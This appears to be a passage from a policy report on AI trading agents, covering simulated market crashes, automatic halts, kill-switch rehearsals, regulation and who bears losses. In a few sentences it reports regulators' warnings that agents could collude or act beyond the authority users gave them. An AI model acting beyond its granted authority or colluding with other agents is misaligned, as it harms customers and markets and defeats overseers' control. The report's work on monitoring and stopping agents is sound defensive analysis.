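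A limit that stops trading can also leave the customer holding shares while the price may still be falling. Wang and Saxena tested this with true news that reduced the share's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their customers ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the halt and limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

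This result favours holding partly because the simulated price always returns to the share's true value. Real investors don't know that value, and a failing company's shares may never recover. A customer who invested borrowed money could also lose the position before any recovery. The simulation supports stopping the agent first, but a person may still have good reason to sell.

### The cost of false halts

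A sensitive trigger also stops agents when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, the automatic halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could not trade for about 24 minutes of the hour. They bought after small falls, and their own orders moved the price enough to set off the halt. Luna's agents never traded in a calm market, so they had no false halts.

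Raising the trigger from three to five times the normal one-minute movement reduced false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With this higher trigger and the hard limits both in place, every fall was still within 1.5 percentage points of the result without agents.

A ten-minute halt reduces the expected profit on the previous section's $10,000 spot trade from $30 to $10. Suppose a firm that makes such trades would lose $10,000 to an undetected fault about once every ten years, or $1,000 a year on average.

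| Trigger | False halts a year | Cost of false halts | Share of faults it catches in time | Loss avoided a year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 40 | $800 | 90% | $900 | $100 |
| Looser | 8 | $160 | 70% | $700 | $540 |

In this invented case, the firm should choose the looser trigger. If the possible loss were larger, say $50,000 per fault, the sensitive trigger would be better, with a net benefit of $3,700 a year compared with $3,340 for the looser one.

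### How much the simulation can show

The crash depends heavily on agents acting at about the same time. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the false report crashed the market far less often.

| Change to the simulation | Runs that crashed with 200 agents | Runs that crashed with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Each agent decides on its own cycle | 0% | 13% |
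| The report reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents follow five different investor styles | 4% | 100% |
| Agents use a mixture of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Ordinary investors buy twice as much | 0% | 100% |

With 600 agents on different cycles, 97% of runs crashed. Different cycles therefore raise the number of agents needed for a crash but don't remove the risk. Similarly, splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

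Using a mixture of models hardly helped against the false report, since all three usually sold in response to it. Faster models made an outside crash worse, with the fall deepening from 17.3% to 35.9% when DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes. In every variation, the halt and limits kept the falls close to what they were without agents, and this consistency is stronger evidence for these controls than any single result.

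Wang and Saxena estimate that 1,500 agents could crash a market five times as deep, which they note is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. This comparison makes a crash look easier than it is, because each simulated agent holds about $30,000 of a single company's stock. Together, 1,500 agents would hold $45 million, about 18% of the $250 million that Robinhood reported across all of these accounts. A crash caused by today's retail agents would probably have to start in a small company's stock, though the amounts in these accounts are growing.

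The evidence that agents behave alike is also mixed. Ren and colleagues describe simulated markets in which similar prompts led agents to trade in similar ways. They also cite Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. These findings are compatible because herding usually means copying others, and agents that ignore each other can still sell together if they all read the same report. No study in their survey had applied a standard measure of herding to agents in live trading, so nobody yet knows how often agents trade alike outside simulations.

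### What published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena also examined 15 academic designs for trading agents. No paper described a halt that works without waiting for a language model, and none combined a record of where news came from with a requirement for a second source. They rated each design on four aspects of its behaviour in a crisis. Of the 60 ratings, 39 were the lowest possible and none were the highest.

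Seven of the designs have published code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. One paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that are missing from its code. Two other designs include safety features that the program never uses. A firm that adopts such a design needs to test the controls itself, because controls described in a paper may be missing from the code.

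These are research prototypes, and none of the published code can send an order to a broker. If someone connected one to a real account, the broker's own limits would still apply. The ratings also involve judgement, and a language model that rated the same papers disagreed with the human experts on 53% of the ratings. It is easier to verify that the code has no limits. Banks may have similar gaps. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

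### What people do after a stop

People choose a stop's trigger in advance. After the stop, they have to find out what the agent owns from the broker's list of holdings and open orders instead of the agent's own record. Any order that was partly filled when the stop took effect needs particular attention.

In the earlier example of linked trades, suppose an agent has bought $50,000 of one oil company's shares, but the stop blocks the planned short sale of another's. A person can then make the short sale, sell the shares or keep them. The shares typically gain or lose about $100 in ten minutes, so the person can usually take a few minutes to decide. If the firm is trading with a lot of borrowed money, there may be no time to decide, so it should write a rule in advance for closing the position.

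The kill switch should also block the agent from closing positions, because the agent may be wrong about what it holds. A person or a simple separate program can then place the closing orders. They need a login that still works after the switch is triggered, which is worth testing before an emergency.

Deciding to restart an agent needs more care than deciding to stop it. An unnecessary stop usually means missing some trades, but restarting a faulty agent can repeat the original loss. Wang and Saxena recommend saving the state of the model and its memory, then replaying the day's events with clean data to find out whether a false input caused the problem. They also recommend restarting with less borrowing and stricter confirmation requirements. None of the 15 designs has a recovery procedure that begins automatically after a crash.

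A simpler restart procedure for a retail customer would be to check the holdings, read what the agent did and approve its first few orders individually. Orders that were waiting before the stop should lapse, since they rely on old prices. The market should also have to be calmer than the level that triggers a stop before the agent restarts, or the agent could start and stop repeatedly. If a 1% fall in a minute stops the agent, the firm might wait for ten minutes without a move above 0.3% before restarting it.

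A broker that has halted many agents shouldn't release them all at once, because they might make the same decision together again. The simulation with different cycles suggests that spreading the restarts over ten minutes or more would help, although Wang and Saxena didn't test this.

### Rehearsing a stop

A firm can rehearse an automatic halt by connecting a test copy of the agent to a recorded price feed and adding a sudden fall. The test copy should have several open orders, including one that is partly filled. The clock starts when the false price crosses the trigger. The times below are from an invented rehearsal.

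| Event | Time after the trigger |
|---|---|
| The halt software records the fall | 0.4 seconds |
| It refuses the agent's next order | 0.5 seconds |
| The test broker confirms the last cancellation | 6.8 seconds |
| The person on duty opens the alert | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| That person has a correct list of holdings | 7 minutes |
| A named manager decides whether to restart | 25 minutes |

An agent that can lose $2,000 a minute could lose about $230 before the last cancellation, compared with $21,500 under the human response in the earlier drill. The rehearsal also shows how long the customer would hold an unwanted position while people decide what to do.

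The firm should repeat the test with the language model switched off, since the halt mustn't depend on the model. It should also test with the connection to the broker cut. If the software can't cancel orders without that connection, someone needs a phone number for the broker's trading desk and the authority to use it. In another run, the test agent should keep sending orders after the stop, so the firm can check that none gets through.

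A test system may behave differently from the real one, so once the rehearsal succeeds, the firm can place a very small real order at a price far from the market, press the kill switch and check that the broker cancels the order. The firm can also run the trigger on a year of past prices to count false halts. A change to the agent's software, its broker connection or its permissions is a good reason to rehearse again.

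### Stopping agents across the whole market

The main argument for the market-wide kill switch that Breeden raised as a possibility is that a single firm can't see what other firms' agents are about to do. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that another Bank of England policymaker, Jonathan Hall, has warned that agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November adds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

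The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some industry and academic members worried a kill switch might itself impede payments across the financial system. Members also discussed whether agents might act too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers, and some asked whether the danger was new compared with ordinary algorithmic trading. These were members' views, not the Bank's policy.

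Traders may also rush to sell before a halt they expect. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016, and they closed the market early twice in four trading days before being suspended. A switch that stopped every agent would remove buyers as well as sellers, including agents like Gemini's that sometimes bought after a fall. The withdrawal of automated buyers contributed to the 2010 flash crash.

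Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, writes about AI in general and finds it unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. In a market, an official risks acting too late if they wait for good evidence, and stopping trading over a harmless fall if they don't.

Halts at individual brokers avoid some of these problems. In the simulation, nobody needed to know what all the agents were planning, because the halt depended on a public price. Brokers could apply such a halt only to agents' orders and leave payments and customers' own trades alone. Robinhood's separate accounts for agents would make that fairly easy. A central switch would then be a backstop for agents whose brokers had no halt or one that had failed, but it would need a reliable way to identify those agents' orders.

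Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, proposes segmenting markets to preserve a human fallback. People could then keep trading in one segment if agents caused trouble in another, but each segment would probably have fewer buyers and sellers on an ordinary day.

Central banks are building a simulation that could help them choose between these options. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to compare language-model portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules. The project's web page, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), listed the work as ongoing in June and gave no results. A summary sheet, also titled *Project Logos*, includes plans to study how agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. Because the project concerns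 portfolio allocation, its results may be more useful for spotting agents that gradually buy the same assets than for designing a halt that must work within seconds.

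## What the rules require and who answers for a loss

Regulators are still studying how agents behave in markets, but brokers and trading firms already have legal duties to limit, monitor and stop automated orders. None of the three main rules requires a person to approve each trade.

| Rule | Who must comply | What the software must do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 (US) | Brokers with direct access to an exchange | Reject orders above set limits | Receive trade reports, review the limits every year and certify them |
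| RTS 6 (EU, with a UK version) | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Block oversized orders, raise alerts and cancel open orders | Authorise updates, watch trading live and restart a halted strategy |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU, from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Let a person override and stop the system | Oversee the system while it runs |

### Limits before an order reaches the market

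A US compliance reviewer would start with Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or seem to be duplicates.

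The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these limits. A spending limit written in an agent's prompt or enforced by the customer's own software doesn't meet this requirement. The broker can assign some regulatory checks to another registered broker by contract, but it keeps overall responsibility.

The SEC's market access rule mainly requires firms to have risk controls, and it makes people responsible for them. Surveillance staff must receive an immediate report of each trade, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, whose account limit couldn't block an order. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, a small fraction of its trading loss.

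The rule gives retail customers limited protection because its credit limits protect the broker. Suppose an agent spends a customer's entire $20,000 in cash on one volatile stock at the market price. The customer has paid in full, so the broker has no credit exposure and no reason under this part of the rule to refuse the order. The check for duplicate orders might stop an agent that buys $500 of the same stock every minute, but only if the broker treats orders a minute apart as duplicates. The rule covers only securities, so it generally doesn't apply to an agent buying ether on a cryptocurrency exchange.

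### Kill functions, live monitoring and annual checks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that EU law defines this as trading in which a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order. A system that only chooses where to send the order doesn't count. An agent that decides which shares to buy, how many and when fits the definition.

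The legal definition also refers to "limited or no human intervention", so a system in which a person really decides on each order may fall outside it. A firm relying on this exception would probably have to show that its reviewers do more than click a button. RTS 6 separately exempts algorithms from its testing rules if they only recommend trades and a person places the orders by hand.

RTS 6 requires both people and controls. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every trading venue, and to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each one. The article on this "kill functionality" doesn't mention blocking new orders, which a full kill switch also does. Separate provisions require arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market and for managing the positions it leaves behind. A reviewer should test order cancellation,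 algorithm shutdown and position management.

While the firm is sending orders, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor the trading live. Software must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. RTS 6 requires people to respond only "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline. In the invented drill described earlier, the steps after detection took 7 minutes 15 seconds, so a firm could raise every alert on time and still be slow to stop its agent.

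RTS 6 requires software to count how often a strategy has executed and disable it after a set number, so stopping repeated orders doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time. Only a designated member of staff can turn the strategy back on. Before the firm can send an order that its controls have blocked, the risk function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The Citigroup trader, by contrast, was able to dismiss hundreds of soft warnings without anyone else's agreement.

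Once a year, the risk function must write a report validating the firm's algorithms and controls. Internal audit checks the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. The firm must also test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

The rules on updates are harder to apply to a language model. A person chosen by senior management must authorise every substantial update to a trading algorithm, and the firm must record who made and approved each material change. An outside company that hosts the model may change it without asking the firm, but the firm remains fully responsible for software it buys. The firm could require a fixed model version in its contract and have its own software halt the agent if the version changes.

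A private customer isn't an investment firm, so these duties don't apply to someone whose agent trades through a broker's app. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must apply its own limits and monitoring to their orders, but retail apps don't usually provide such access.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unusual behaviour, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

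The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading. The financial uses it does include are assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. In their survey of agents under EU law, Nannini and colleagues treat a finance agent as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. For agents that give investment advice, they point instead to MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services.

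A bank's agent would therefore come under Article 14 when it refuses someone a personal loan but not when it buys $50,000 of shares. It is less clear whether the article covers an agent that decides how much a customer may borrow to buy shares, since that may count as assessing creditworthiness. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

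Article 14 doesn't yet apply to any of these uses. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the postponed uses.

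### What supervisors have said about agents

Supervisors have said a good deal about agents, but most of it isn't binding. In the US, FINRA's binding Rule 3110 requires each brokerage to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The rule applies to agents as it does to any other tool.

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of the regulator's 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them. It lists matters that firms "may wish to consider", including where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. A brokerage doesn't break a rule by itself by leaving out one of these measures, but if customers then lost money, an examiner could cite the omission as evidence that the firm's supervision wasn't reasonable.

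ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, included a section on AI in its February 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading. The briefing is non-binding and mainly helps national supervisors apply existing rules consistently. The law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, still advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

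The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, held a forum on AI and agentic finance on 28 October 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that CFTC chair Michael Selig gave the example of a household appliance that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries. He asked whether developers of agentic software should register, who is responsible for what it does and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. The current framework assumes that regulators can identify each participant and its role. Selig's remarks imposed no new duties. He promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

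The FCA's 2025 review checked how firms that trade by algorithm were applying existing rules, and created no new ones. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) summarises the review's findings as outdated policies, unclear accountability and insufficient testing. If firms struggle to meet the rules with conventional algorithms, they will probably find it harder with agents that change more often.

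The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, has been working on sound practices for AI during 2026. It can't bind firms directly, so any practices it issues would take legal effect only through national authorities.

Han notes that US bank regulators have, for now, left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, their revised guidance on model risk. Banks still have their general duties, but they can't use this guidance as a checklist for an agent.

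### Who bears the loss when a retail agent errs

Under Robinhood's terms for outside agents, the customer bears the loss. The broker treats every order from the agent as the customer's own investment decision and tells customers, "You assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents". Customers must also review the account's activity, monitor its positions and make sure the agent is working as intended. Robinhood warns that agents can be hard to monitor or stop, so customers may be unable to carry out these duties.

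The table shows the likely position under terms like these. A court or arbitrator could decide differently on the facts.

| What went wrong | Who bears the loss at first | Who else might have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's instruction was vague | The customer | Probably nobody |
| An outside agent misread a clear instruction | The customer | Perhaps the agent's provider, depending on its own terms |
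| The broker's software ignored a limit the customer had set | The customer | The broker, because its own control failed |
| An investment firm's agent made a bad trade for clients | The clients | The firm, if it broke its duties to them |

The legal position may also differ if the broker supplies the agent. US brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and a regulator might treat the agent's choice of a share as a recommendation.

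A broker can use its terms to pass trading losses to customers, but US law voids any term that waives compliance with the Securities Exchange Act or the SEC's rules under it. The broker must still apply its order limits and supervise its business, whatever the customer has agreed to. If a regulator finds that the broker broke a rule, the customer isn't automatically compensated and usually has to bring a separate claim.

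An investment firm has a wider duty because it makes decisions with other people's money. It has to supervise its staff and the systems they use, and it can't meet that duty by telling clients to watch the account themselves.

### Two Sigma's unsupervised models

The SEC's settlement with Two Sigma, a US investment firm that trades largely by computer model, shows how a firm can fail to supervise its models. In January 2025 the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to the SEC, Two Sigma's staff had by March 2019 identified weaknesses in how the firm protected its models, but the firm didn't fix them until August 2023.

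Staff at Two Sigma could change settings in live models without anyone else's approval. One researcher did this to more than a dozen models, and the firm then made investments for clients that it otherwise wouldn't have made. Some funds gained and others lost, and Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that did worse. The $90 million penalty covered a breach of whistleblower protection rules as well as poor supervision.

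The firm needed a control that stopped anyone from changing a live model alone. A kill switch wouldn't have helped because the trades didn't look like a malfunction. Approving trades individually wouldn't have helped much either, since a reviewer would have seen an ordinary order from a trusted model. No language model was involved, but for an agent, the same control has to cover the prompt, the tools, the model version and the limits.

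CFA Institute uses the case to illustrate "governance drift", in which a system gradually gains freedom while oversight stays the same. Suppose a firm raises its agent's order limit from $500 to $1,000 because approvals are slow, and doubles it again three months later. Each step may seem reasonable, but together they quadruple the largest order that nobody reviews. A reviewer who compares the current limits with the ones senior management first approved will notice the total increase more easily than one who checks only the latest change.

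### Whether a named overseer is a liability sponge

Critics of human oversight argue that a nominal overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they couldn't control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the rest. In the accidents she studied, including the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, public accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although automation had shaped what they could see and do.

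The clerk in the invented overnight sale at the start of this report is in that position. The log records a human decision on every order, so the firm can blame the clerk, who had neither the information nor the authority to stop the sale.

Blaming the clerk also weakens the firm's reason to fix the system. Suppose a control costs $200,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 1%. It saves $400,000 a year on average, so it's worth buying. But if the firm could avoid 60% of the loss by blaming an employee, for example by escaping a fine and keeping its clients, the control would save it only $160,000 a year, and the firm would do better not to buy it.

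But naming a responsible person can have the opposite effect if that person controls the budget. A chief executive who has to certify the order limits has a reason to ask whether they work. The UK applies this idea more broadly. Under its senior managers regime, regulators can act against a named executive who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Such an executive can hire another reviewer, lower a limit or keep an agent switched off, none of which the clerk can do.

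Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different people. Holding someone responsible improves controls when that person can change them. Otherwise it mostly shifts the blame. In the Knight, Citigroup and Two Sigma cases, the penalties described here fell on the firms, which is some reassurance that a regulator won't simply accept the nearest employee as the culprit.

The objection applies most strongly to retail customers. They bear the loss and have a duty to monitor, but they can't redesign the broker's software or inspect the model. They can choose a small balance and tight limits, which gives them real but limited control.

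### Records that show a person could have intervened

After a loss, a firm may have to prove that its overseer had a genuine chance to prevent it. Han's "Verifiability Gap" helps explain why an approval log is not enough. The gap is the shortfall between the evidence needed to justify a decision that someone delegated to an agent and the evidence available afterwards:

gap = the larger of 0 and (verification required − verification available)

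The more authority an agent has, the more evidence the firm needs. The firm needs little for an agent that summarises market news, but for one that trades on its own, it needs enough for an auditor to establish why the agent acted and reconstruct how. Without that evidence, the firm may be unable to account for even a good trade.

Firms can't rely on running the agent again to reproduce a past decision. Han gave 32 invented financial cases, including trades and portfolio rebalancing, to four releases of the model Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. The second release gave the same most common decision as the first in every case, but agreement later fell to 29 of the 32. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases differed from the first on different cases, so an auditor couldn't tell from the overall rate which past decisions were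 affected.

The arrangement of agents can also change the decision. Han used a smaller model whose settings he could fix completely, and a single agent and a group of ten each repeated their own decisions perfectly, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. An auditor who knows the model version but not the arrangement could therefore reconstruct the wrong decision.

Consistent answers can also mislead an auditor. When Han increased the number of agents to 40, the group escalated all eight money-laundering cases, although a single agent had cleared some of them. The decisions looked reproducible because the system had stopped distinguishing between cases.

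Han's experiments test whether an auditor can reconstruct a decision. To show that a person could have intervened, a firm also needs records about that person. The table links these records to the five conditions for meaningful intervention.

| Condition | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| The person could notice the problem | When the software raised the alert, when the person opened it, and who was on duty |
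| The person could understand it | The exact screen they saw, the original instruction, the agent's data and handoffs, and the model version |
| The person had authority | A dated list of who may refuse an order, stop the agent or restart it |
| The person had the means | Results of recent kill-switch tests, and proof that the person's login worked |
| The person could act in time | The broker's times for each order, fill and cancellation |

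Suppose the software raised an alert at 02:14:05 and a harmful order filled at 02:16:00. If the clerk opened the alert at 02:14:50, and recent tests show that a stop takes 40 seconds, the clerk had 30 seconds to read it and decide. That might be enough to check a list of agreed warning signs, but not to trace a fault. If the clerk opened the alert at 02:51, the records show that no human intervention was possible, even if the log contains approvals.

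RTS 6 already requires firms to keep some of these records. They must log material software changes, identify the source of every order and compare their own trading records with those of brokers and exchanges. FINRA says only that firms may want to consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use.

The firm should save the evidence when the agent acts and store it where the agent can't change it. Han also argues that a firm should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially, rather than on a fixed date. RTS 6's annual review could miss several model updates, so a firm needs both the annual review and renewal after material changes. A retail customer can keep a simpler record by saving the original instruction, the approval settings and the broker's trade confirmations.

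### What the 72% figure measures

Wang and Saxena cite a claim about US banks that comes from an American Banker headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The original survey doesn't support the claim.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April. When asked in which area of AI incident response their institution was "least prepared", about 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The other options were compensating customers and preparing for attacks.

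The results add up to 100%, so each person seems to have picked one area. Someone whose bank had excellent kill switches would still have counted towards the 72% if the bank's other procedures were slightly better, and a person at a bank with no kill switch might have picked a different area. The survey also counted people instead of banks, and several people may have worked for the same bank.

The meaning had already shifted before the headline, when a May press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The question hadn't asked that. The survey does show that bankers see stopping and reporting as weaker points than the other two areas, but it doesn't estimate how many banks lack either. Its questions mostly concern lending, debt collection and fraud detection, not trading.

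A better survey would ask each bank when it last stopped a live model and how long that took. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production "isn't a control". Chabria also wants banks to decide in advance who may use the switch, what should trigger it, what replaces the model, and who tells the regulator and the customers.
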